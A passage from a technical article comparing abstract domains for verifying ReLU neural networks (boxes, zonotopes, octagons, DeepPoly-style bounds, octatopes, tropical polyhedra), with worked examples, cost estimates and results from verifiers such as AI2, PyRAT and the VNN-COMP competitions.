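All three shapes are also limited by being convex. In the same network, y1 never exceeds 0.25 when x1 lies in [−0.25, 0.25]. *Static analysis of ReLU neural networks with tropical polyhedra* points out that no convex shape containing all the values of (x1, y1) can prove even that y1 stays below 0.5 there. Any such shape must contain the line between the values (−1, 0) and (1, 1), which reaches y1 = 0.625 at x1 = 0.25. Tropical polyhedra, which can be non-convex, describe the set of values exactly. A simpler remedy is to repeat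 the analysis with x1 restricted to [−0.25, 0.25], where even a box gives the correct upper bound of 0.25.

### Weights that octagons cannot follow

The weights so far have all been 1 or −1, which favours the octagon. Now let an input a range over [0, 1], and let the first layer compute y1 = a and y2 = 2a. Neither value is negative, so ReLU changes nothing. A neuron in the next layer computes y2 − 2·y1, which is always zero.

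The box has y1 in [0, 1] and y2 in [0, 2], which gives an output range of [−2, 2]. The octagon also records that y2 − y1, which equals a, lies in [0, 1]. Writing the output as (y2 − y1) − y1 then gives [−1, 1]. No tighter range is possible, because the octagon contains the points (y1, y2) = (1, 1) and (0, 1), where the output is −1 and 1. In the zonotope, y1 = 0.5 + 0.5·ε1 and y2 = 1 + ε1, so the output is exactly zero.

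The octagon's relative advantage over the box shrinks as the weight grows. If y2 is k times y1, with k at least 1, the output y2 − k·y1 ranges over [−k, k] for the box and [−(k − 1), k − 1] for the octagon. For k = 10, the ranges are [−10, 10] for the box and [−9, 9] for the octagon.

Octagons can also lose a relation among three neurons, even when every weight is 1 or −1. In the first network, h1 − h2 − x is always zero. A residual network, which carries a layer's input past that layer and adds it back later, could compute this quantity. The octagon allows the point x = 0, h1 = 1, h2 = 0, where the quantity equals 1, because no bound on a single pair excludes it. The zonotope gives 0.25·ε2 − 0.25·ε3, which is not exact but is tighter than the octagon's result.

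| Quantity | True range | Box | Zonotope | Octagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 1] | [0, 1] |
| h1 + h2 | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| h1 − h2 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−1, 1] |
| h1 − h2 − x | 0 | [−2, 2] | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1, 1] |
| y2 − 2·y1 | 0 | [−2, 2] | 0 | [−1, 1] |

General weights turn an octagon into a polyhedron whose sides have slopes an octagon cannot have, so the analyst has to build a new octagon at every layer. The formulas in *Static analysis of ReLU neural networks with tropical polyhedra* compute it directly from the weights and give relations that the standard rules for program assignments would miss. In the running example, those rules would be no more precise than intervals.

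But the formulas start from a box, so they ignore any relation between the layer's inputs. For y2 − 2·y1 they return [−2, 2], even if the previous octagon includes the bound that y2 − y1 lies in [0, 1]. Using that bound requires a linear program, and the tightest octagon needs one for each of its 2d² bounds. Bak, Dohmen and colleagues (2024), in *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification*, avoid rebuilding the octagon by working with affine images of octagons. Zonotopes don't need rebuilding either, because the image of a zonotope under an affine map is exactly another zonotope.

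### The cost of a dense layer

Evaluating a dense layer with d inputs and d outputs at a single point takes d² multiplications, one for each weight. Propagating a box through it takes two such passes, one for the lower bounds and one for the upper bounds.

A zonotope needs one pass for the centre and one for each of its m noise symbols, for a total of (m + 1)·d² multiplications. The ReLU rule adds only about m multiplications per neuron.

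An octagon rebuilt from a box has 2d² bounds. Each is a weighted sum of d terms, so computing them all takes about 2d³ multiplications. Closure for the ReLU step then works on a 2d × 2d matrix and takes at least (2d)³ simple steps.

The table applies these counts to layers of 100 neurons. It assumes that the network starts with 100 noise symbols and that every neuron is unstable, so each layer adds another 100.

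| Shape | Operations in layer 1 | Operations in layer 10 | Total for 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 20,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Zonotope | 1 million | 10 million | 55 million |
| Octagon, rebuilt from a box | 10 million | 10 million | 100 million |

The octagon takes the most computation here, but the amount per layer stays constant while the zonotope's rises. On these rough counts, the two totals are equal at 19 layers. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* gives the general growth rates for L layers as L·d² for boxes and L²·d³ for zonotopes. The zonotope's rate contains L² because later layers carry the symbols from all the earlier ones.

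Stable neurons add no symbols, so the number of symbols grows more slowly when the input set is small or the bounds are tight. More precise bounds can therefore also save time, because looser bounds make more neurons look unstable.

### Reducing the noise symbols

To limit computation, verifiers merge noise symbols during the analysis. The merged zonotope must contain the original one, so the result remains sound but usually becomes looser.

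One common method, due to Girard, keeps some symbols and puts a box around the contribution of the rest. For each neuron, the analyst adds up the absolute values of the coefficients to be removed and uses the total as the coefficient of one new symbol. Another method, due to Scott, absorbs a surplus symbol into the ones it keeps by writing its coefficients as a combination of theirs, then scaling theirs up to compensate.

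The first network shows how much the choice can matter. Its zonotope has three noise symbols, and suppose the analyst wants two. Boxing all three gives

h1 = 0.25 + 0.75·δ1, h2 = 0.25 + 0.75·δ2,

where δ1 and δ2 are new symbols. For absorption, the coefficients of ε3 are (0, 0.25), which equal −0.5 times those of ε1 plus those of ε2. Removing ε3 therefore multiplies the coefficients of ε1 by 1.5 and those of ε2 by 2:

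h1 = 0.25 + 0.75·δ1 + 0.5·δ2, h2 = 0.25 − 0.75·δ1.

| Zonotope | Range of h1 + h2 | Range of h1 − h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, three symbols | [0, 1] | [−1.5, 1.5] |
| After boxing | [−1, 2] | [−1.5, 1.5] |
| After absorption | [0, 1] | [−2, 2] |

Boxing preserves the bound on the two neurons' difference but makes the bound on their sum looser than a plain box would. Absorption does the opposite, so the better method depends on whether the next layer adds the two neurons or subtracts them.

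Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, make this decision for each symbol by estimating how much each method would widen the set after the next affine map and picking the one that widens it less. Before a final check, the analyst can use the property's directions instead of the next map, so that merging adds less looseness where the proof needs precision. On eleven test scenarios, their method was tighter than the best of four fixed methods in almost every case and took about 10% longer on average. The scenarios were simulations of nonlinear dynamical systems, so the gain for neural networks remains to be measured.

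Repeated boxing is especially harmful, and its effect is known as wrapping. Suppose each layer rotates a square by 45 degrees and the analyst encloses the result in an upright square. The true set never grows, but each enclosure is √2 times as wide as the one before, so after eight layers the enclosure is 16 times too wide.

Keeping more noise symbols tightens the enclosure only up to a point. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) reports a test in which a network's output set was repeatedly fed back in as its input set. Raising the limit from 20 to 200 noise symbols per dimension made the enclosure about ten times smaller after 20 steps. Little changed between 100 and 200, so most of the looseness remaining at 100 must have come from something other than merging symbols, probably the approximation of the activation functions.

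Reduction is unavoidable for networks that apply the same layer repeatedly until the values settle, because the number of steps has no fixed limit. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators* handles these networks with its CH-Zonotope domain, which merges symbols during the analysis to keep the representation at a constant size.

### Running a box and a zonotope together

The box and the zonotope fail on different quantities in the first network, so an analyst can run both and keep the tighter result. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, always run a box alongside the other shapes and intersect the bounds at ReLU layers. Adding a box to a zonotope analysis takes little extra computation.

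In the example, the intersection gives the exact ranges [0, 1] for the sum and [−1, 1] for the difference. The zonotope consists of all points (h1, h2) with h1 and h2 in [−0.5, 1] and h1 + h2 in [0, 1]. Removing the points where h1 or h2 is negative leaves the same triangle as the octagon gives, without any splitting or closure.

Tighter bounds also help in later layers. Suppose the next layer contains the neurons ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1.2) and ReLU(h1 − h2 − 1.2). Both always output zero, but the box can show this only for the second neuron, and the zonotope can show it only for the first. When the analysis uses both shapes together, neither neuron is unstable, and the zonotope needs no new noise symbols.

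The analyst must compute the property on the zonotope itself to benefit from shared symbols at the end of the network. Lemesle and colleagues give an example with the outputs 3·ε0 + 2·ε1 − 2 and ε0 + 2·ε1, where the first should never exceed the second. Their separate ranges, [−7, 3] and [−3, 3], overlap, so they can't prove the property. The first output minus the second is 2·ε0 − 2, which lies in [−4, 0], so the property holds. PyRAT therefore adds a final affine layer that computes such differences.

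Intersecting the ranges isn't always enough to prove a property. For y2 ≥ y1, the box gives a lower bound of −1 on y2 − y1 and the zonotope gives −1.25, so even the better bound doesn't prove it. PyRAT also offers constrained zonotopes, which add the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z for each unstable neuron. These inequalities cut the DeepZ strip down to a triangle with half the area.

Finding the range of a neuron in a constrained zonotope means solving a linear program, but a valid bound doesn't require the exact solution. For example, h2 is never negative, so adding it to h1 − h2 gives an upper bound of h1, which is at most 1. Adding any other non-negative multiple of h2 also gives a valid upper bound, though perhaps a looser one. PyRAT searches for good multiples by gradient ascent and can stop at any time with a sound result.

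For y2 − y1, a constrained zonotope raises the lower limit only to −0.75, because it still approximates each neuron separately. Splitting on the sign of z1 completes the proof. If z1 is negative, y1 is zero, and the added inequality y2 ≥ 0 gives y2 ≥ y1. If z1 is positive, y1 equals z1, and the zonotope contains the exact relation z2 ≥ z1, so y2 ≥ z2 ≥ y1.

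## Image classifiers: what zonotopes prove that boxes cannot

The small examples show where each shape loses precision, but not how often this matters in a network of realistic size. Gehr and colleagues made the first large comparison of boxes and zonotopes on neural networks. Their system, AI2, predates DeepZ and joins the two cases of each unstable ReLU neuron in one zonotope.

### Brightening an image

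The properties in the comparison concern how image classifiers respond to brightening. For a brightening size δ, every pixel with intensity at least 1 − δ may take any value from its own up to 1, and the other pixels stay fixed. For example, if δ is 0.2 and three pixels have intensities 0.6, 0.85 and 0.9, the first stays at 0.6, the second ranges over [0.85, 1] and the third over [0.9, 1]. The property holds if the network gives every image this allows the same label as the original.

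Each pixel varies independently, so the set of brightened images is a box. Boxes and zonotopes can both represent this set exactly, so any difference between them arises inside the network.

Gehr and colleagues used ten images from MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10, with six brightening sizes from 0.001 to 0.085, giving 60 properties per data set. Their fully connected networks range from three layers of 20 neurons to nine layers of 200. Their convolutional networks have four convolutional layers, two max-pooling layers and three dense layers, with up to 53,000 neurons. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small block of its input. AI2 handles this by cases, as it does ReLU, with one case for each value that might be the largest.

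### What each shape proved

On the MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, AI2 proved 11 of the 60 properties with boxes and 43 with zonotopes. Boxes proved none of the properties for brightening sizes above 0.005, while zonotopes proved at least half at every size. Boxes use interval arithmetic, which lets all 200 neurons in a layer take their worst values at once, and the error builds up over nine layers.

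The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where boxes proved 25 properties and zonotopes 35. One reason may be that some photographs have few pixels close to full brightness. If no pixel reaches 1 − δ, the set contains only the original image, and any shape can prove the property.

The results for the convolutional networks were similar. For MNIST, boxes proved none of the properties at sizes of 0.025 and above, while zonotopes proved 80% of them at 0.025 and 0.045. For CIFAR-10, boxes and zonotopes proved the same properties at the two largest sizes.

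Zonotope analysis averaged less than ten seconds per property on the fully connected MNIST networks. It took up to a minute and a half on the convolutional networks for MNIST and up to an hour on those for CIFAR-10. General polyhedra took several days on the smallest networks, so Gehr and colleagues left them out of the results.

Some of the 17 properties that zonotopes left unproved on the largest MNIST network may be false. Reluplex, an exact solver, found real counterexamples to some of the 60 properties but proved none of them within its limit of one hour per property. On networks with up to 600 neurons, zonotopes and Reluplex proved roughly the same properties, apart from some on which Reluplex crashed, so the looseness of zonotopes rarely mattered there.

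In a second experiment, a zonotope can represent the input set exactly. The fast gradient sign method is an attack that changes all the pixels of an image together, along one direction computed from the network. The images it can reach form a line segment, which is a zonotope with a single noise symbol. The smallest box around that segment lets every pixel change independently, so it contains far more images than the attack can produce.

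Gehr and colleagues used these lines to compare defences against the attack. For 20 images, they searched for the largest attack size at which AI2 could prove the label unchanged. The average was 0.026 for an undefended network, 0.031 and 0.042 for two defences, and 0.209 for a third, which trains the network on stronger, multi-step attacks. These averages are lower limits on the true robustness, and part of the increase under the third defence may come from its network being easier to analyse.

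### Keeping the ReLU cases apart

Enclosing both ReLU cases in one zonotope discards information because that zonotope also has to cover the space between them. AI2 can instead keep a set of zonotopes and pass each one through the later layers separately.

The network with h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x), for x in [−1, 1], shows the benefit. If x is positive, h2 is zero and h1 is 0.5 + 0.5·ε, with ε in [−1, 1]. If x is negative, h1 is zero and h2 is 0.5 + 0.5·ε. Together, these two line segments describe the possible values of (h1, h2) exactly.

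Suppose a later part of the network computes

h1 − ReLU(h1 − h2).

The result is always zero. In the first case, h1 − h2 equals h1 and is never negative, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the two terms cancel. In the second, h1 is zero and h1 − h2 is never positive, so both terms are zero. The new ReLU neuron is stable within each case but unstable over the whole set.

No single convex shape can prove this, because it must also contain the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), where the result is 0.5.

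The number of zonotopes can double at every unstable neuron, so Gehr and colleagues cap it at N. When a set has more than N zonotopes, AI2 picks two whose bounding boxes have nearby centres, replaces them with one zonotope that contains both, and repeats this until N remain. The running time grows polynomially with N, so an analyst can choose N to balance precision against running time.

Raising N to 64 helped only a little. Gehr and colleagues report a total of 45 proved properties for the largest MNIST network, up from 43 with single zonotopes, but they also report gains at each of the four largest brightening sizes, which would make the total at least 47. Either increase is small compared with the 32-property difference between zonotopes and boxes.

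A likely reason is that 64 pieces are enough to separate every combination of cases for only six neurons, while each layer has 200. The merging rule also doesn't take the property into account, so it may join the two pieces that were most important to keep separate.

Later verifiers use another form of this idea, called branch and bound. They split the problem on one neuron's sign or one input's range, bound each part separately, discard the parts they have proved and split the rest again. They never merge the parts, and they can choose each split based on the property they are checking.

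### One line below and one above

DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr, Püschel and Vechev published in 2019, changes the shape of the pieces rather than their number. It gives each neuron one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons. CROWN, a 2018 method, works similarly.

For an unstable ReLU neuron whose input z lies between l and u, the bounds are

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l),

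where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. DeepZ, the zonotope rule by Singh and colleagues, needs two parallel lines. DeepPoly has no such restriction, so the lower line can be flat and stay at zero.

The analyst finds the range of a later quantity by substituting these bounds backwards, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. In the small network, h1 is at most 0.5·x + 0.5 and h2 is at most −0.5·x + 0.5. If the lower bounds have a slope of zero, both are at least zero, so h1 − h2 is at most 0.5·x + 0.5, which never exceeds 1.

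| Quantity | True range | Slope 0 | Slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 + h2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| h1 − h2 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1.5, 1.5] |
| h1 − h2 − x | 0 | [−1, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] |

A slope of 0.5 makes the two lines parallel and reproduces the DeepZ results. A slope of zero gives the exact range for both the sum and the difference, which neither the box nor the zonotope gives alone, but does worse on the third quantity. The best slope depends on what the analyst wants to prove, so α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN, uses gradient ascent to search for good slopes.

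### Measured speed and precision in 2026

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) ran boxes, DeepZ and DeepPoly on the same queries in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*. The queries concern an attacker who can change any three pixels of an image to any values. An MNIST image has about 80 million sets of three pixels, too many to check one by one. The existing tools Calzone and CoVerD instead check larger sets of pixels, because a network that tolerates any change to a larger set also tolerates any change to three pixels within it. In some queries, more than 100 pixels can vary.

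On one MNIST network with 750,000 queries from CoVerD, DeepPoly took 8.08 times as long as the zonotope analysis, DeepZ, and 9.54 times as long as the box. The zonotope therefore took only about 1.2 times as long as the box. Its run lasted about 80 minutes, so DeepPoly would need more than ten hours.

The measured time gap between box and zonotope is much smaller than their multiplication counts would suggest. On a powerful graphics processor, the box took about five milliseconds per query, a long time for so little arithmetic. Fixed overheads probably account for much of that time. The gap may be larger for much larger networks, where arithmetic takes up more of the total.

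The gap between DeepZ and DeepPoly also depends on the queries. A zonotope needs few noise symbols if only a few pixels change and most neurons are stable, but DeepPoly's backward substitution does not shrink in the same way.

Das and colleagues found DeepPoly too slow for their full evaluation, so they continued with only the other two shapes. The table gives some of their results for Calzone's queries.

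| Network | Proved with DeepZ | Proved with boxes | DeepZ time | Box time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 96.5% | 89.7% | 4,925 s | 4,265 s |
| MNIST, patch-certified | 92.4% | 94.6% | 5,293 s | 4,310 s |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 54.3% | 13.0% | 5,071 s | 4,328 s |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 58.1% | 14.4% | 5,227 s | 4,298 s |
| CIFAR-10, patch-certified | 97.6% | 98.9% | 5,997 s | 4,935 s |

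In these five cases, zonotopes took 15% to 23% longer than boxes. For the CIFAR-10 network with standard training, they produced about four times as many proofs. For the patch-certified networks, whose training already includes bounds on what an attacker can do, boxes proved slightly more. Boxes can do better because a DeepZ zonotope doesn't always lie inside the box.

The timings also depend on the software. On a convolutional MNIST network, the box analysis took 8,752 seconds and DeepZ took 4,781, although both proved 84.5% of the queries.

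### Checking whether one shape contains another

Besides carrying a shape through the network, some methods have to check whether one shape lies inside another. Boxes have a much larger advantage in the second task than in the first.

Proof reuse is the main example. Suppose a verifier has stored a set T at layer k, called a template, after proving that every point in T leads to the correct label. If a new query produces a shape S at layer k that lies inside T, the new property also holds, and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

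To check that S lies inside a convex shape T, the verifier can take each flat face of T in turn and test whether S stays on the inner side. If S is a zonotope with centre c, and g_1, …, g_m are the columns of its matrix, its furthest reach in a direction v is

v·c + |v·g_1| + … + |v·g_m|.

Each test is therefore quick, and the total time depends on the number of faces of T. A box over d neurons has 2d faces, so a layer of 200 neurons needs 400 tests. An octagon for the same layer may need 80,000, which is slower but still possible. A zonotope with m noise symbols in d dimensions can have as many as 2·C(m, d − 1) faces, where C(m, d − 1) is the number of ways to choose d − 1 symbols from m. That is 335,920 faces for ten neurons and 20 symbols, and about 10^59 for 100 neurons and 200 symbols.

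Checking that a zonotope lies inside a box is easy, but checking that even a box lies inside a general zonotope is hard. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* therefore propagates queries as zonotopes and stores templates as boxes. It also discusses DeepPoly shapes as templates, but checking containment in them requires solving a linear program, which the paper describes as too slow for this purpose.

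To build a template, the verifier first lets every pixel change by up to some amount and searches for the largest amount at which it can still prove the label. It then draws a box around the resulting zonotope at layer k. The box is looser than the zonotope, so the proof may fail from that layer onwards. If it does, the verifier shrinks the box until the proof succeeds.

In one test, an attacker can change any 2 × 2 patch of an MNIST image. Each of the 729 possible patch positions needs its own proof. Changing four pixels arbitrarily is very different from changing every pixel slightly, but the resulting sets of neuron values often overlap heavily after a few layers. With templates at layers 2 and 3 of a seven-layer network, 94.1% of the patch positions matched a template, and the time per image fell from 2.14 to 1.11 seconds.

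A match in an early layer saves more work, but matches are more common in later layers. With a single template in the same network, the speed-up was 1.08 at layer 1, 1.83 at layer 2, 1.72 at layer 3 and 1.49 at layer 4.

Tighter templates don't necessarily save more time. In a further experiment, *Shared Certificates* builds templates from training images and uses them on test images, so that one proof can cover many images. It compares plain boxes with boxes that have extra linear constraints, which cut off corners where the proof fails. The results below are for small changes to all pixels, with up to 25 templates per label and layer.

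| Template | Queries matched | Time for the whole test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 292 s |
| Box | 59.2% | 243 s |
| Box with extra constraints | 64.3% | 246 s |

The extra constraints raised the share of matches, but the checks took long enough to cancel the gain.

Proof reuse can also slow verification, by up to 14% when few queries matched in Das and colleagues' test of a fixed policy of one template at each of layers 2 and 3. On the CIFAR-10 network with standard training, no query matched.

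They trace many such failures to unstable neurons, whose intervals include both positive and negative values. A neuron that is unstable in a query is also unstable in any template containing that query, because the template's interval for that neuron must contain the query's. A template that covers many different queries therefore has all of their unstable neurons. Each one loosens the bounds in later layers, until the verifier can no longer prove the template.

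The tool FastCert tries 200 sample queries per image before the main run. It then chooses the layers and the number of templates, or turns reuse off if reuse wouldn't save time. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy.

### The leading verifiers of 2025 and 2026

The annual competition VNN-COMP runs verifiers on a shared set of networks and properties. A tool earns ten points for each proof or valid counterexample and loses 150 for each wrong answer. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools seem to be converging on CROWN-style linear bounds, computed on graphics processors and combined with branch and bound.

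That year's winner, α,β-CROWN, has this design and scored 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points in the regular track. PyRAT, which relies on several kinds of zonotope, came third with 1,228.4, and CORA, another zonotope tool, came fourth with 987.2.

A loose bound on the whole problem matters less when a verifier uses branch and bound, because it can split the problem into thousands of parts and bound many of them at once. A fairly tight bound that can be computed efficiently on a graphics processor can then be better than a very tight one that requires a linear program for every neuron.

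*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools, and the table shows the shapes that seven of them use. A star set resembles PyRAT's constrained zonotopes, with linear constraints on the noise symbols.

| Place in 2026 | Tool | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | linear lower and upper bounds |
| 2 | Vibecheck | linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets |
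| 3 | PyRAT | several kinds of zonotope |
| 5 | NNV | star sets, with zonotopes as a first filter |
| 6 | CORA | zonotopes |
| 9 | SuperSimple | linear bounds, without branch and bound |
| 13 | Agate | boxes, with splitting of the input ranges |

Tools near the top of the ranking therefore still use zonotopes, both as the main shape and as a quick step before a more precise one. Vibecheck combines almost all of these methods, and its developers wrote it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code.

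The ranking is weak evidence about the shapes, because it also reflects how well each tool searches for counterexamples and how many kinds of network it supports. Agate came last partly because a bug made its counterexamples invalid. SuperSimple's result is more informative. The tool searches for a counterexample, computes linear bounds and stops if the bounds don't prove the property, yet it finished ahead of four other tools.

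Boxes are also still commonly used to describe inputs. In the safeNLP benchmark, the networks classify sentences that a language model has converted into lists of 30 numbers. For each sentence, the benchmark's developers generated variants with the same meaning and recorded the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier must prove that the network classifies every point in this box correctly. As with the recorded sets for the Audi network, the proof doesn't cover a new variant that falls outside the box, as some may.

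Octagons appear in none of the thirteen tool descriptions. DeepPoly-style linear bounds can represent general weights, unlike octagons. A layer of 200 neurons needs only 400 of these linear bounds, compared with up to 80,000 octagon bounds.

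## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks: when octagon constraints pay

When a network has few inputs, an octagon over its inputs needs far fewer bounds than one over its neurons. The networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, have five inputs: the distance and direction of another aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. An octagon over these inputs has 50 bounds.

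The collision-avoidance system has 45 networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. A network scores five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong left", and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. Properties 3 and 4, two standard tests for verifiers, concern another aircraft directly ahead of the one using the system. In property 3 the other aircraft is approaching, and in property 4 it is flying away but more slowly than the aircraft using the system. In both cases, "clear of conflict" must not get the lowest score.

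Bak and colleagues used these networks to test two shapes, the octatope and the hexatope, which put octagon-type bounds on noise symbols.

### Octagons over noise symbols

Octatopes, hexatopes and star sets use the zonotope's formula, x = c + M·ε, but put different limits on the noise symbols.

| Shape | Limits on the noise symbols | How to find a neuron's range |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | an interval for each symbol | add up absolute values |
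| Hexatope | intervals, and bounds on differences of pairs | minimum-cost flow |
| Octatope | intervals, and bounds on differences and sums of pairs | minimum-cost flow, on a graph about twice as large |
| Star set | any linear inequalities | linear program |

An affine map changes c and M but not these limits, so all four shapes pass through affine layers exactly. But an analyst has to rebuild a plain octagon at every layer.

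The extra bounds let a hexatope represent any triangle, which no zonotope can do because zonotopes are symmetric about their centre. The constraints 0 ≤ ε1 ≤ ε2 ≤ 1 describe one triangle, and an affine map can turn it into any other.

With the same number of noise symbols, octatopes can represent every hexatope, and star sets can represent every octatope. More symbols can make up for simpler constraints. For example, any octatope can be written as a hexatope with twice as many symbols, because Miné's doubled variables turn bounds on sums into bounds on differences.

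### Finding a range by minimum-cost flow

To find a neuron's largest value, the analyst maximises a weighted sum of the noise symbols. If all the constraints are bounds on differences, this is equivalent to a minimum-cost flow problem, which means finding the cheapest way to ship goods through a network of routes.

Suppose ε1 and ε2 each lie between −1 and 1 and differ by at most 0.5, and the analyst wants the maximum of 2·ε1 − ε2. The shipping network has a depot for each symbol and one for the number zero. A constraint ε_i − ε_j ≤ b becomes a route from depot j to depot i that costs b per unit. The weights 2 and −1 mean that depot 1 needs two units and depot 2 sends one, so depot 0 sends the other.

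One plan sends the unit from depot 2 to depot 0 at a cost of 1, then sends two units from depot 0 to depot 1 at a combined cost of 2. The total of 3 is the bound that the intervals alone would give. A cheaper plan sends one unit directly from depot 2 to depot 1 for 0.5 and another from depot 0 to depot 1 for 1, for a total of 1.5.

Each plan gives a valid upper bound because it corresponds to adding up constraints. The plan with the lower total adds ε1 − ε2 ≤ 0.5 to ε1 ≤ 1, which gives 2·ε1 − ε2 ≤ 1.5. The plan with the lowest total always gives the exact maximum, here reached at ε1 = 1 and ε2 = 0.5.

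Some algorithms solve minimum-cost flow problems in a number of steps that depends only on the number of depots and routes, however large the costs are. Nobody has found such an algorithm for general linear programs. Bak and colleagues also cite a textbook claim that network simplex, a specialised method for flow problems, runs 200 to 300 times as fast as the ordinary simplex method. They therefore hoped that octatopes would be more precise than zonotopes and faster than star sets.

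### Ruling out linear programs during an exact analysis

In *The Octatope Abstract Domain for Verification of Neural Networks*, Bak, Dohmen and colleagues (2023) experiment with exact range computation, which finds all the outputs a network can produce from a set of inputs. They give two reasons why its speed matters. A verifier that keeps refining an over-approximation eventually does almost as much work as an exact analysis. And when a network controls a vehicle over many cycles, the over-approximation error from each cycle carries into the next, so the result may become too imprecise to be useful.

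The computation starts with a star set that represents the inputs. At each neuron, it finds the largest and smallest possible input values. If the neuron is unstable, it splits the star set into a positive and a negative part, sets the neuron's output to zero in the negative part, and carries both parts forward separately. Each split adds a linear constraint but no noise symbols, so an ACAS Xu star set always has five noise symbols.

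Finding the neurons' ranges takes most of the time, because each bound requires solving a linear program. To solve fewer linear programs, the analyst first encloses each star set in a simpler shape. If this shape shows that a neuron's input can't change sign, the exact bound is unnecessary. Otherwise, the analyst still solves the linear program.

A split also adds a constraint that the filter must handle. The easiest option is to ignore it, which is sound but loose. **Domain contraction** instead tightens the limits on the noise symbols to fit the part that remains.

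For example, let ε1 and ε2 range over [−1, 1], and suppose a split leaves only the points where 2·ε1 − ε2 ≥ 1. The remaining points form a triangle of area 1.

| Filter after the split | Limits on the noise symbols | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotope, constraint ignored | both in [−1, 1] | 4 |
| Zonotope, contracted | ε1 in [0, 1], ε2 in [−1, 1] | 2 |
| Hexatope or octatope | the same, and ε2 ≤ ε1 | 1.5 |

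A later neuron with input ε2 − ε1 − 0.1 is always off in this triangle. The hexatope and octatope both show this, but the contracted zonotope allows inputs up to 0.9, so the analyst would have to solve a linear program.

### Fewer programs for neurons, more for the filter

Bak and colleagues counted the linear programs for seven combinations of property and network. The table shows the combined totals for the two kinds of program, for property 3 on the network labelled 1–6.

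| Filter | Programs for neuron bounds | Programs to tighten the filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91,762 | 0 | 91,762 |
| Zonotope, constraints ignored | 11,152 | 0 | 11,152 |
| Zonotope, contracted | 3,382 | 12,765 | 16,147 |
| Hexatope | 2,635 | 38,400 | 41,035 |
| Octatope | 2,571 | 115,200 | 117,771 |

Octatopes leave the fewest programs for neuron bounds. No filter could reduce that number below 1,886, because the remaining neurons can actually take both signs. But tightening the octatopes takes so many programs that the total is higher than with no filter. In all seven cases, the plain zonotope has the lowest total and the octatope the highest.

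The bounds on sums add especially little. Octatopes need 64 fewer programs than hexatopes to compute neuron bounds, but 76,800 more to tighten the filter.

To limit this work, Bak and colleagues store a witness for each bound, a point in the star set where the bound is tight. They solve a new program only when a split excludes that point. This seems to have seldom helped, because the number of programs solved is close to the number needed to recompute every bound in 1,280 rounds of tightening, at 10 programs per round for zonotopes, 30 for hexatopes and 90 for octatopes.

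An octagon over five symbols has only 50 distinct bounds. The figure of 90 probably comes from Miné's doubled variables, which represent each of the 40 bounds on pairs twice. Computing each bound once would reduce the tightening to about 64,000 programs and the total to about 66,600. That would be better than no filter in this case, and in five of the seven, but still far worse than a zonotope.

These totals don't measure running time, since one linear program can take much longer than another. They also leave out the optimisations over the octatope itself. Property 4 on network 2–7 required 38,748 of these, the same as the number of linear programs needed without a filter.

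Bak and colleagues timed these optimisations with two solvers. Gurobi, a commercial linear-programming solver, took 0.17 milliseconds per call. Network simplex, from the Python library NetworkX, took 1.9 milliseconds and failed on about 0.65% of calls because of numerical problems. Over the whole run, that comes to about 7 seconds for Gurobi, and about 74 seconds and 250 failures for network simplex.

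The comparison is weak evidence about the algorithms, because it is between a heavily optimised commercial product and a general-purpose library. The problems are also tiny, so fixed overheads may account for much of the running time. Bak and colleagues conclude that an overall speed-up will require better flow solvers and more efficient domain contraction, and they expect these improvements to be easier than speeding up linear programming further.

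A faster contraction method already exists for intervals. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) compares exact tightening with a rule that takes one constraint and one variable at a time and sets all the other variables to their most favourable values. In the triangle example, 2·ε1 ≥ 1 + ε2 and ε2 ≥ −1 give ε1 ≥ 0 without a linear program. Both methods verified every instance in the test, averaging 278 seconds with the rule and 823 seconds with exact tightening. A similar rule for sums and differences could remove much of the octatope's extra work, but would probably also loosen the filter.

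This use of octagons requires a small number of inputs. If each pixel of a 28 × 28 image had its own noise symbol, an octagon over the 784 symbols would have more than 1.2 million bounds to tighten after each split.

### Exact ReLU with tropical polyhedra

Octatopes handle affine layers exactly but have trouble with the splits that ReLU requires. The tropical polyhedra in *Static analysis of ReLU neural networks with tropical polyhedra* have the opposite strengths. They use an arithmetic in which the maximum replaces addition and ordinary addition replaces multiplication, so ReLU, which is max(0, z), is linear.

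To see how this helps, return to the paper's two-neuron layer, with z1 = x1 − x2 − 1 and z2 = x1 + x2 + 1 for inputs between −1 and 1. The tightest intervals and difference bounds are

−3 ≤ z1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ z2 ≤ 3, −4 ≤ z1 − z2 ≤ 0.

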